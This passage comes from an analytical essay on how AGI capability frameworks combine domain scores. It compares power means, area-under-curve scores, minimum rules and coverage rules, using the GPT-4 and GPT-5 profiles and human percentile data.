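The exponent p sets an exchange rate between domains. One extra point in a weak domain is worth (stronger score / weaker score)^(1−p) extra points in a strong one. GPT-5 scores 90 for knowledge and 30 for speed, a ratio of 3, so a point of speed is worth one point of knowledge at p = 1, three at p = 0 and nine at p = −1. Choosing a value of p means accepting trades like these, which are easier to judge than the exponent itself.

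Fourati doesn't pick one. He thinks that p = 1 hides serious failures, while a very low p gives almost no credit for real progress. Instead he calculates the power mean for every p from −1 to 1, draws the results as a curve, and takes the average height of the curve as a final score. He calls it AGI_AUC, for "area under the curve"; "area score" will do here. These are his results, which use the earlier 58% figure for GPT-5:

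| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (ordinary mean) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Area score | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scores above 50 out of 100 on the ordinary mean but 24 on the area score. Fourati regards even this as an upper bound, because of the zeros hidden inside the domain scores.

The area score avoids choosing a single p but still requires choosing a range of p. Fourati calls −1 to 1 moderate and offers no other evidence for it. For the current GPT-5 profile, the area score is 23 over his range, 45 over 0 to 1, and about 16 over −2 to 1.

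### What to do with a zero

GPT-5's zero for memory storage causes the same problem as the zeros inside the domains. It would make the geometric mean zero and the harmonic mean undefined, because calculating the harmonic mean involves dividing by each score. Fourati again replaces the zero with a small floor, 0.000001.

What that number means depends on the scale. His formula has scores running from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of 0.000001 would give GPT-5 a geometric mean of about 10. His published figure of 16 is what comes out if the scores run from 0 to 1 instead, so his floor is in effect a millionth of full marks. (His text also describes the geometric mean as collapsing to near zero for both models, which is true of GPT-4 but doesn't match the 16 in his own table.)

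The table below gives all the figures for GPT-5, recalculated from its current profile, which has a mean of 57. The first column keeps the zero and uses the formulas' limits as a score approaches zero. The last column applies no floor and assumes GPT-5 had scored 30 for memory storage.

| | Zero kept | Floor of 0.000001 | Floor of 0.01 | Memory storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 57 | 57 | 57 | 60 |
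| p = 0.5 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 15 | 39 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 9 | 49 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Area score | 22 | 23 | 36 | 54 |

The geometric mean of the same profile is 0 with no floor, 15 if the zero score is raised to a millionth of full marks, and 39 if it is raised to a hundredth. Most readers will never notice which floor was used. Both floors mean "practically nothing" to a person, but with ten domains and one zero, each tenfold cut in the floor lowers the geometric mean by about a fifth. This continues however small the floor gets, so there is no natural value for it.

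The area score depends less on the choice of floor. As the floor shrinks, the score settles at about 22, because the half of the curve below p = 0 falls to zero and the half above it barely changes. So 23 or 24 fairly represents what Fourati's method gives if GPT-5's memory really is absent. The comparison between the two models depends on the floor even less. With a floor of 0.01, the area scores are 12 for GPT-4 and 36 for GPT-5, still a threefold improvement.

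A zero on the memory tests doesn't prove that memory is absent, because the marks come in whole points and a system that could do a little of what the tests require would probably also get a zero. Fourati says the floor can be viewed as the smallest competence a test could detect. If the marking can't detect anything below about half a mark, the floor should be 0.05, which makes the geometric mean 45 and the area score 44. Fourati's reading of the floor therefore supports a figure nearly twice as high as the one he publishes.

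The same problem affects his simulation of a future model. He raises GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30, leaves its other scores unchanged, and finds that the area score rises substantially. He concludes that modest improvements in the weakest domain can bring disproportionate gains. The ordinary mean rises by only 3 points, from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean rises by 39, from 15 to 54. But 23 of those 39 points come from raising memory storage from a millionth of full marks to a hundredth (a score of 1), a change no user would notice. The other 16 come from raising it from 1 to 30, the improvement that matters. His conclusion still holds, since 16 points is much more than 3, but most of the effect is an artefact of the floor.

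### The same method on seventeen benchmarks

Fourati also applies the method to four models from 2025, treating each of the 17 public benchmarks mentioned earlier as a domain. None of the 68 scores is zero, so the floor never applies and the effect of p is easier to see. He publishes an area score of 67 for Gemini 3 Pro and shows the rest as curves. The other figures here are calculated from his benchmark results.

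| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 71.9 | 58.2 | 56.5 | 55.2 |
| Geometric mean | 67.3 | 39.7 | 42.3 | 36.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 61.0 | 10.8 | 16.8 | 6.7 |
| Weakest benchmark | 23.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Area score | 67 | 37 | 40 | 33 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first by every measure, and its score drops relatively little as p falls. It improves on Gemini 2.5 Pro, including on tests where the older model scored very low, such as ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures whether a model can find things on a computer screen (72.7% against 11.4%).

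The order of the next two models does depend on the rule. GPT-5.1 is ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ordinary mean and behind it on all the others. Part of the reason is a real difference on ScreenSpot-Pro, where GPT-5.1 scores 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. But about two-thirds of the gap between their harmonic means comes from MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, where GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. If GPT-5.1 had also scored 1.6%, its harmonic mean would have been 14.2 instead of 10.8. Hardly anyone would say that either model can do these problems, and a difference of 0.6 points could easily be luck. A low p makes the result depend most on the scores near zero, which testers often measure least precisely in relative terms.

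### The comparison with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati compares the area score and the ordinary mean with results on difficult reasoning tests to show that the area score is more accurate. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that a system can't solve by recalling its training data, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. Both scores are much closer to GPT-5's area score of 24 than to its mean of 58. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to its area score of 7 and far from its mean of 27.

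This is weak evidence. A percentage of puzzles solved and an average height of a curve are different quantities, and there is no reason why they should be equal even if both were perfect measures. It is also only two comparisons, on two different tests. The 17-benchmark results in the same paper don't show the pattern: Gemini 3 Pro has an area score of 67 and got 31% on ARC-AGI-2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 33 and got 5%. (The two sets of area scores cover different lists of domains, so this doesn't refute his claim about the ten-domain profile, but it gives no help to the idea that area scores track ARC-AGI-2 in general.)

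Later models have passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2. Under Fourati's method, the highest area score a system without memory storage can get is 38, with perfect scores in the other nine domains. If a model that solves 90% of the puzzles still can't store memories, its two scores will be more than 50 points apart. Both scores were low in 2025 for unrelated reasons, ARC-AGI-2 because models found the puzzles hard and the area score because they had no lasting memory.

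A lower p needs a different justification, most naturally how much a weak ability limits the work a system can do.

### Weak links in economics

Economists have used the same formula for decades to describe production. In their version the sᵢ are quantities of inputs, such as labour and machinery, the result is the amount a firm or a country produces, and each input usually has its own weight. They call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily producers can replace one input with another when its relative price rises, and it depends only on p:

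σ = 1 / (1 − p)

At p = 1 the elasticity is infinite, so the inputs are perfect substitutes, like two brands of the same fuel. The elasticity is 2 at p = 0.5, 1 at p = 0, and one half at p = −1. As p approaches −∞, the elasticity approaches zero, and producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, like taxis and taxi drivers. Production can continue without one of the inputs if the elasticity is above 1, but at 1 or below, a single missing input stops it.

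Some economists, including Charles Jones, call such inputs weak links. If poor work on one task in a job spoils the rest, making the other tasks cheaper or better adds less and less, and the task that hasn't improved comes to limit total output. A programmer who writes code ten times faster but tests it at the old speed doesn't deliver ten times as much working software.

Evaluators could choose p by estimating the elasticity of substitution between domains, meaning how easily strength in one replaces weakness in another in real work, rather than by picking an exponent that looks moderate. An elasticity of 0.5 between memory and reasoning would give p = −1, and an elasticity of 2 would give p = 0.5.

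Choosing p is hard because domain scores are test marks, not quantities, so we can't directly infer the elasticity between a reasoning score and a memory score from, say, the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour. The right p also depends on whether a person works with the AI. A person supervising an assistant can remember last week's decisions for it, so a memory score of zero takes some of the person's time but doesn't stop the work. The same score can make an agent fail if it works alone for a month. A high p could therefore be reasonable for one use of a profile and a low p for another.

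The other difficulty is that using a single exponent assumes every pair of domains is equally substitutable. Good recall of facts can probably make up for some weakness in storing new ones, but speed can't make up for blindness. Economists handle this by nesting, where they average similar inputs with a high p and then combine the groups with a lower one. For example, the ordinary mean of GPT-5's scores for knowledge, memory storage and memory retrieval is 43, and the geometric mean of that figure and the other seven domain scores is 55, with no floor needed. Someone who thinks no other ability can replace memory storage would keep that domain separate and get zero. Both methods use p = 0 between groups and differ only in which domains they allow to substitute for each other.

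### Unequal weights

An ordinary average can also give some domains more weight than others. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that it should, and that equal weights treat intelligence as a flat checklist. He compares a fast system that can't store memories with a slow one that has plenty of knowledge. The slow system can still learn and reason over time, while the fast one can't build on its experience. He therefore considers the two failures very different, even though an equal-weight average deducts the same amount for each.

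His alternative takes most of its information from research on people. Psychologists summarise the tendency of people's abilities to go together with a general factor, g. Some abilities go with g more closely than others: reasoning does so strongly, and processing speed less so. Reynolds proposes this weight for each domain:

wᵢ = λg̃ᵢ + μs̃ᵢ, with λ + μ = 1

Here g̃ᵢ is the domain's share of the total association with g, s̃ᵢ is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on that domain, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. He proposes that evaluators publish the equal-weight score next to the range of scores as λ varies. If the two differ by more than ten points, the unevenness of the profile matters, and if they differ by less than five, equal weights did no harm.

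He gives one set of weights, which he calls illustrative. Reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics get 13% each, and working memory gets 12%, as does reading and writing. Vision and hearing get 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%. In the running example, these weights raise GPT-5 from 57 to 64 and GPT-4 from 27 to 30.

His weights therefore undercut his own objection that equal weighting is too lenient towards a system with no memory storage, because they give memory storage less weight than equal weighting does. A system with a zero in memory storage and perfect scores in the other nine domains would rise from 90 to 93. I don't think different illustrative numbers would fix this, because the weights come from the association with g, which shows how far differences in people's memory go along with differences in their other abilities. Almost every healthy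 adult can store some memories, so the data contain little information about what happens when the ability is missing.

In any weighted average, raising a domain's weight makes a failure there lower the score more, but never makes it disqualifying. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) score how closely an AI system resembles human cognition. They give half the weight to whether its internal mechanisms match those in theories of the mind, and a quarter each to the breadth of its abilities and to how well its performance matches people's. They write that these last two should not compensate for missing mechanisms. But under their formula, a system with none of the mechanisms and full marks for breadth and performance gets about 0.5 out of 1, the same as a system with all of the mechanisms and nothing else.

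Reynolds's second proposal deals with missing memory much more effectively. He objects that evaluators test a system once, when an ability may not last. A model might get 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow in a fresh session. He therefore wants three further measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Profile stability is how well the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives when testers wait a few days, take away tools, or rephrase the questions.
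- Durable learning is the share of newly taught material that the system still knows after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, in new sessions with no notes and no tools.
- Error decay is how far the system reduces its mistakes over about five attempts with minimal feedback.

He combines the three with a geometric mean because he thinks strength in one can only partly make up for weakness in another. With scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the geometric mean is about 0.55, while the ordinary mean would be 0.67. He also sketches levels of regulation that require both a minimum weighted score and a minimum stability. The lowest level requires a score above 60% and stability above 0.75, though he stresses that the numbers are placeholders.

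GPT-5's score of 64 would pass the first condition. Its zero for memory storage suggests that it retains nothing between sessions, and if so, it would fail the second. Reynolds uses the same floor of a millionth, so if GPT-5 scored 0.9 on the other two measures, its stability would be about 0.01. A floor of a hundredth would raise that to about 0.20. The floor is as arbitrary as before, but it hardly matters here because both results are far below 0.75.

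All of this is still a plan, which Reynolds illustrates with invented systems. He lists predictions that could prove him wrong if they fail. One is that two systems with nearly equal total scores but different stability will perform differently in real use within six months. He also suggests setting the weights without human data, by deliberately weakening one ability of an AI system and measuring how much the others suffer. That experiment would also help settle the value of p, since it measures how much the rest of a system depends on its weakest part.

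### Averages in everyday use

Most people who compare AI models by a single number use an index of benchmark results, not a cognitive profile. A widely cited example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). A point gained in one category offsets a point lost in another, so a model that scored zero in science could still get 75 out of 100.

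The company is much stricter within individual tests. In AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out office tasks in simulated business software, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks any rule, however much of the task it finished. In GDP.pdf, which has questions about long professional documents, an answer must meet every criterion. In FrontierCode 2.0, an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. The index therefore uses something close to a minimum rule within a task and an ordinary average across categories. The stricter rule seems sensible for a task, since a report with one invented figure may be worthless, but the company gives no argument for why weaknesses should matter so much within a task and so little between fields.

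The AA-Omniscience test contributes 15% of the total, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding hallucinations. Lowering a model's hallucination rate by two points therefore raises the total as much as raising its accuracy by one. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article about version 4.0, reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 88%, and that Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43% correctly with a rate of 58%. On the current weights, Claude's lower hallucination rate would slightly outweigh its lower accuracy, and the test would add 6.4 points to its total, compared with 6.0 for Gemini.

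Version 4.0 was an average of ten tests, and the leading models scored between 48 and 51 overall. On one test, a set of physics problems at the level of doctoral research, they scored between 4.6% and 11.6%, and several other models solved none. A geometric mean would have given those other models a total of zero, even though very few people can solve such problems. An ordinary average suits a list like this better, because a zero can mean that a test is very hard rather than that the model lacks a basic ability.

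Models with equal totals can have quite different profiles. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3, with strengths in different places. For version 5.0, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 and scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. The geometric mean of these scores is about 24 and the harmonic mean about 22. When no score is close to zero, the choice between power means changes the result by only a few points, even if the best category scores three times as high as the worst, so the choice matters little.

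The abilities that the index leaves out probably matter more. Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning, speech and languages other than English separately, so a weakness in any of them has little or no effect on the total. The index also barely tests memory storage, the domain that makes the rules give such different results for GPT-5. AA-Briefcase, one of the tests with the largest weights, simulates business projects that last several weeks, but the model does each task in a separate run and doesn't carry over its earlier work. Testers may also give it standard files instead. This makes the results easier to compare, but it also means that a model loses no points for lacking lasting memory.

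Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions, weighting each capability by how often it comes up in that field's work (*Capability Indexes Methodology*). In the finance and accounting index, planning and carrying out multi-step tasks counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. These weights are easier to defend than equal ones because they reflect how often the work requires each skill, but they don't measure how much damage the lack of a skill does. An accountant may need to recall last year's agreement with a client only twice a month, but forgetting it could cause a serious mistake.

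Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index differently, with a relative of the item-response models mentioned earlier. A basic model of this kind assumes that each system has a single hidden ability, θ, and that its expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. Statisticians estimate all three quantities together from a large table of results. The main advantage over an average is that systems don't all have to take the same tests, because the estimates of difficulty allow for the differences.

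In the standard version of this method, a system gets no extra penalty for failing an easy test. If every system takes the same tests, the ability estimate θ depends only on a weighted total of the scores, with the a values as the weights. Suppose ten benchmarks are equally hard and have the same a value. A system that scores 90% on nine of them and zero on the tenth gets the same θ as one that scores 81% on all ten. The failure shows up only as a poor fit between the model and the data. If the first system had never taken the tenth test, its θ would have matched that of a system that scored 90% on all ten.

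## Letting the weakest domain set the level

An average can leave a complete failure almost invisible in the total. Under the minimum rule, the same failure decides the result. Evaluators find the system's lowest domain score and read the level from that score alone:

score = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

Under this rule, a system reaches a level only if it meets that level's threshold in every domain, which is a stricter requirement than under any of the power means.

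### From "most tasks" to a floor

Researchers at Google DeepMind seem to have moved towards this rule since they published the Levels of AGI. The original scheme requires a minimum performance over "most" tasks. In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues write that "the floor level of general capability determines the 'level' of AGI progress". They cite the original scheme for this but omit the qualifier "most".

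They give no formula for the floor, and their descriptions of it don't quite agree. In one passage, they say AGI requires a floor "across all skills", which is the minimum rule. In another, they describe the floor as a baseline alongside "lagging valleys of lower performance", but nothing can lie below the floor if it is the lowest point. They may mean the level a system reaches on nearly everything, which would be the same as the original rule.

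Other papers interpret the scheme in the same two ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), interpret it as requiring performance at the 50th percentile "across most tasks". *Defining AI Agents* describes a minimum performance threshold across tasks, without the "most". Gabriel also co-wrote the jaggedness paper, so he has co-written papers with both wordings within a year.

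Burnell and colleagues are clearer in the framework they published in March 2026. They expect a system above the human median on all ten faculties to perform well in many real situations, and they say that one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They write that a system that trails people on even one faculty "cannot match the generality of human intelligence". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* interprets the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues just as strictly, as requiring parity across the whole profile, so a jagged system does not pass.

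### The case for the rule

One argument for the rule is that a single weak domain can limit performance on work with several steps. Suppose a job has five steps, each using a different domain, and a system succeeds at each of the first four 95% of the time and at the fifth 20% of the time. If any failed step ruins the job, and failures are independent, the system completes about 16% of its jobs (0.95⁴ × 0.2). Perfecting the four strong steps would raise that only to 20%, while bringing the weak step up to 95% would raise it to 77%.

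However, the same arithmetic doesn't quite lead to the minimum rule. A system that succeeds at each of five steps 80% of the time completes about 33% of its jobs. A system that succeeds at one step 40% of the time and always succeeds at the other four completes 40%, yet the minimum rule scores it half as high. The share of jobs completed is the product of the five success rates, and ranking systems by that product is the same as ranking them by their geometric mean. The arithmetic therefore supports using the geometric mean, which is the power mean with p = 0.

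A better argument for the minimum is that some weaknesses rule out whole kinds of work. One memory task that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is formatting a balance sheet to a new standard that the user explained earlier in the week. A system without lasting memory can't do this, however much accounting it knows, unless somebody explains the standard again. Burnell's team similarly expects that a system that can't plan will probably struggle with long projects, and that one with poor social understanding will do badly in complicated dealings with people. These expectations are reasonable, but the team says researchers still need to test them on real work.

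Fourati adds evidence from psychology that limits in working memory or processing speed hold back people's higher-level reasoning. This supports the rule less than it seems to, because if a weak ability lowers the others, their scores already reflect that. The dependence also may not carry over to machines, since GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for memory storage.

Morris and colleagues also think the floor is useful for safety. Planning a biological attack, for instance, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so they expect a rising floor to make such dangers more likely. But they warn against watching only the floor, because a very jagged system could transform parts of the economy long before its weakest skills reach the level of AGI. A level based on the minimum is therefore a much better guide to how general a system is than to how much it will change the world.

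### No progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a lowest domain score of 0, so the minimum rule shows no progress between them. Yet the mean more than doubled, and the number of domains at zero fell from four to one.

Fourati calls the minimum "often too sparse to be practical" for this reason. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30, the minimum would also rise to 30. It would then stay there until both memory storage and speed improved, because speed is also at 30. Raising the minimum from 0 to 50 would take a total gain of 100 points across five domains (memory storage, speed, working memory, memory retrieval and vision), which would raise the mean by only 10 points, from 57 to 67.

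Letting the weakest domain set the level can help a developer decide what to fix next, since it identifies that domain. It is a poor way to track progress from year to year.

### Noise lowers the minimum

Every test score contains some error, and the lowest of several scores is usually one that error has lowered. Suppose a system has the same true skill in every domain, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. With ten domains, the lowest score is on average about 1.5 standard errors below the true score (a standard error is the typical size of the error in a score). With a hundred domains, the average gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

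For example, a system might be able to answer 55% of all possible questions correctly in each of ten domains. Evaluators set a bar of 50% and ask 100 questions per domain, which gives each domain score a standard error of about 5 points. The system's true accuracy is above the bar in every domain, but its lowest score will average about 47%, and it will fail at least one domain about three times in four. Its average over the same thousand questions would clear the bar 99.9% of the time.

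The bias is small when one domain is far below the rest. GPT-5's memory storage score is 30 points below its next-lowest score, so luck has little to do with which domain comes last. The bias is largest when scores are similar across domains, so the rule will be least reliable for systems that are close to passing everything.

Evaluators can remove most of the bias by retesting the weakest domain with new questions and using only the second score. Bad luck on the first test helped make that domain the weakest, but it doesn't make bad luck on the second test more likely.

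### Narrower domains, lower minimum

The regrouped versions of GPT-5's profile showed that the minimum depends on how finely evaluators divide the domains. The division can also change how two models compare. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing memories and retrieving them as two domains. Reynolds does too, but notes that the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory has a single broad ability for both. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which compares the ten domains with the theory, calls that single ability an older, combined factor.

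If evaluators used the older factor and averaged the two memory scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 20 for memory. GPT-5's minimum would rise from 0 to 20, while GPT-4's would stay at 0 because of its zeros in reasoning, vision and hearing. Whether the minimum rule shows progress between the two models therefore depends on how evaluators divide memory, which psychologists have done in different ways.

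The same comparison lists 16 broad abilities from the theory, including smell, touch and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities. If smell were included, any system without a sensor for it would get the lowest level, however well it reasoned. Splitting the ten published domains into their 47 sub-tests would raise the number of zeros in GPT-5's profile from 1 to 18.

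Finer divisions also increase the noise, because each domain gets fewer questions. Suppose the evaluators in the earlier example spread their thousand questions over 100 domains, ten in each. The system's true accuracy is still 55% in every domain, but its expected lowest score falls from 47% to about 17%.

The minimum does have one advantage over an average when domains overlap, because a weakness that lowers two domains equally counts only once.

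### Most people would fail

A person who is above the median on one ability has a good chance of being below it on another. If ten abilities were unrelated, the chance of being above the median on all of them would be 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Real abilities tend to be positively correlated, which raises the chance to 1 in 11 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

The second figure has a short proof. With that correlation, we can write each of a person's ten scores as G + Eᵢ, where G is a part that all ten abilities share and Eᵢ is a separate part with the same spread. If we set the median at zero, the person is above it on ability i when G is greater than −Eᵢ, and above it on all ten when G is greater than all ten values of −Eᵢ. G and the ten values of −Eᵢ are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve, so G has a 1 in 11 chance of being the largest.

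The table extends the calculation to other lists. Its last column shows how the typical person does on their own weakest ability.

| Abilities on the list | Above the median on all, if unrelated | Above the median on all, if correlated at 0.5 | Typical person's weakest ability, if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 6 | 21st percentile |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 14th percentile |
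| 20 | 1 in a million | 1 in 21 | 9th percentile |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 101 | 4th percentile |

If the rule required the 99th percentile on all ten abilities, only about one person in 100,000 would pass, even if the abilities were correlated at 0.5 with each other.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half of their human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the system outperforms different people on each one. If the correlation between each pair of faculties were 0.5, and a system were exactly at the median on all ten, 1 person in 11 would score below it on every faculty and another 1 in 11 would score above it on every faculty. The remaining 9 would be better than the system at some faculties and worse at others.

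Data from medical tests show the same pattern. *Improving the Methodology for Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment in Intellectually High-Functioning Adults* reports results for 730 people with no known neurological, psychiatric or substance-use condition. Of those with 12 years of education, 49.2% had at least one score at or below the 16th percentile, compared with 36.0% of those with 16 years or more. In *Examining Test-Retest Reliability and Reliable Change for Cognition Endpoints*, a study of brain injury, 39.7% of the community comparison group had at least one score at or below the 5th percentile on a longer set of tests.

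Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, in an article for the University of California, part of their case is that no individual can do every cognitive task, so a definition of general intelligence should not require it. They also mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations did not make him any less intelligent. A minimum rule that included motor skills would have put him at the bottom of the scale, and one that included vision would do the same to a blind mathematician. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims like theirs depend on changing the historical meaning of AGI.

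Chen and colleagues are right that a definition of general intelligence should not exclude most people, but this is mainly an argument against setting the bar high. GPT-5's memory is far below the human median, and it would fail even a bar low enough for nearly everyone to pass.

A few people would fail that test too. Some people with severe amnesia reason and speak normally. We don't say that they lack general intelligence, but they may be unable to hold a job or live alone. One missing ability probably shouldn't decide a level meant to show whether a system is intelligent, but a missing ability like memory probably should decide a level meant to show whether the system can work unsupervised.

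### Changing the comparison

Defenders of the rule can reply that it compares systems with groups of people, not with individuals. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is equally good at everything, and they chose this comparison for that reason. An employer can hire one person to write and another to do the accounts, so a system that might take any job has to be competent at both.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes this reasoning furthest. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he defined AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He included Einstein's physics and Mozart's music, along with physical skills. When Kantrowitz suggested that this would be superintelligence, Hassabis disagreed, since individual people had done each of these things. His standard covers everything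 human brains have achieved, so neither Einstein nor Mozart would meet it. Fortune (2026) reports that he saw several gaps in current systems, including continuous learning, long-term memory and planning.

Comparing a system with a group is consistent, but calling the result "human-level" is misleading because a system that passes is more well-rounded than nearly any human.

Evaluators could instead rank the system's score in its weakest domain against people's scores in their own weakest domains. Clinicians do something similar when they check how common low scores are among healthy people. *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery* warns that interpreting single scores without this information can lead to wrong diagnoses.

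The minimum rule rates the imaginary system with percentiles of 95, 93, 91, 60 and 20 as Emerging. Its weakest domain, at the 20th percentile, is about as strong as a typical adult's weakest of five, which is at the 21st percentile in the table.

### Lowering the bar

Another reply is to keep the rule and ask for less in each domain. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, calls his version "minimal AGI", meaning a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the system would have to pass all of these tasks. Teams of people would then search for weak points for months, with full access to the system, and find none. (Some forecasting questions also demand success on every task.)

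The bar has to be very low if most people are to pass in every domain. With ten abilities and correlations of 0.5, it would have to be at about the 2nd percentile for nine in ten people to pass them all. Legg's search for any weak point also offsets some of the leniency of a low bar, because it is like dividing the domains more and more finely. A team that studied one person for months would find something that most other people can do and that person can't.

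### Using a low percentile of domains

Evaluators can also ignore the very worst results and use, say, the 5th percentile of the domain scores. DeepMind's researchers did this when they tested AI agents on 57 Atari video games, scoring each game on a scale where random play is 0 and the human benchmark is 100. *Agent57* (2020) compares an agent of that name with MuZero, which had the highest mean and median scores in the comparison. MuZero's 5th percentile was 0.03, because it had learned almost nothing on a few games. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, and its 5th percentile was 116.67.

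Agent57 also shows how much a strict minimum can depend on the last few domains. It passed the human benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion to pass the last one, Skiing. The Skiing benchmark was so high that a perfect player would have scored only about 108, where 100 matches the human player. If the human player had been slightly better, no agent could have passed Skiing or met the minimum rule.

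Using a low percentile is less strict than using the minimum. With 57 Atari games, the 5th percentile leaves out roughly the worst three. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a newer agent called MEME reached a 5th-percentile score of 100, the human benchmark, after a relatively short training run, while still scoring below that benchmark on some games.

Ten domains are too few for a 5th percentile to mean much, but evaluators can get a similar effect by dropping the lowest score and using the second lowest. This is less noisy because, across ten equal domains, the second-lowest score is expected to fall 1.0 standard error below the true score, compared with 1.5 for the lowest. More people also pass. If the abilities correlate at 0.5, 2 in 11 people are above the median on at least nine of ten. On the running profile, GPT-4 still scores 0 and GPT-5 rises to 30, so the result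 now shows progress. However, the score dropped for GPT-5 is memory storage, the failure that the minimum rule is best at catching.

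## Counting how many tasks clear the bar

Under a coverage rule, the evaluator chooses a bar and a share, and a system passes if it clears the bar on at least that share of its domains or tasks. For example, GPT-5's second-lowest score across ten domains is the highest bar it clears on at least 90% of them. The minimum rule is the strictest coverage rule because it sets the share at 100%, so a system fails if it misses the bar on one domain.

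### The bar and the share

*The Relativity of AGI* writes the condition as

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the bar, δ is the share of failures the evaluator will tolerate, and P is the probability that the system meets the bar on a task drawn at random from an agreed mix. With θ = 50 and δ = 0.2, the system has to score at least 50 on 80% of the tasks. The paper also fixes δ and finds the highest θ for which the condition still holds. This gives a score instead of a pass or fail, and evaluators can compare it with the bars for Competent, Expert and so on. The 5th percentile that DeepMind reported for its Atari agents is a score of this kind, with δ at about 0.05.

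The table gives the score that GPT-4 and GPT-5 reach on various shares of their ten domains.

| Share of domains | Domains needed | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 60% | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| 70% | 7 | 0 | 40 |
| 80% | 8 | 0 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the bar is fixed instead, GPT-5 clears 40 on eight domains, 50 on five, 80 on three and 100 on two. GPT-4 clears the same bars on four, two, one and none. GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 at every share in the table except 100%.

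Small changes to either setting can change the result a lot. If the bar goes up from 40 to 41, GPT-5 passes five domains instead of eight, because working memory, memory retrieval and vision all sit at exactly 40. If the evaluator asks for "more than half" of the domains instead of "at least half", GPT-5's score drops from 60 to 40. That change requires one more domain, which is a tenth of this list but would be only a thousandth of a list of a thousand tasks. For the same reason, a share of 95% is equivalent to the minimum rule on any list with fewer than twenty entries, because every entry has to pass.

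The length of the list also matters, even when the required share stays fixed. With an 80% share, GPT-5's level is 40 on the ten domains but 0 on the 47 sub-tests that make them up, because it scores zero on 18 of the sub-tests and above zero on only 62%.

### "Most", "nearly all" and "a wide range"

The best-known definitions of AGI are coverage rules that state the required share of tasks in words instead of numbers. Todd lists several in *Do we already have AGI?*. OpenAI's requires systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Turing Award winner, requires AI that can match people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do". AI Futures, a forecasting group, describes a system that matches top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks", and Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI refers to "a wide range of non-physical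 tasks". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes a 2024 remark by Demis Hassabis that set the bar at "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". As the previous section described, he had raised it to all such tasks by 2026.

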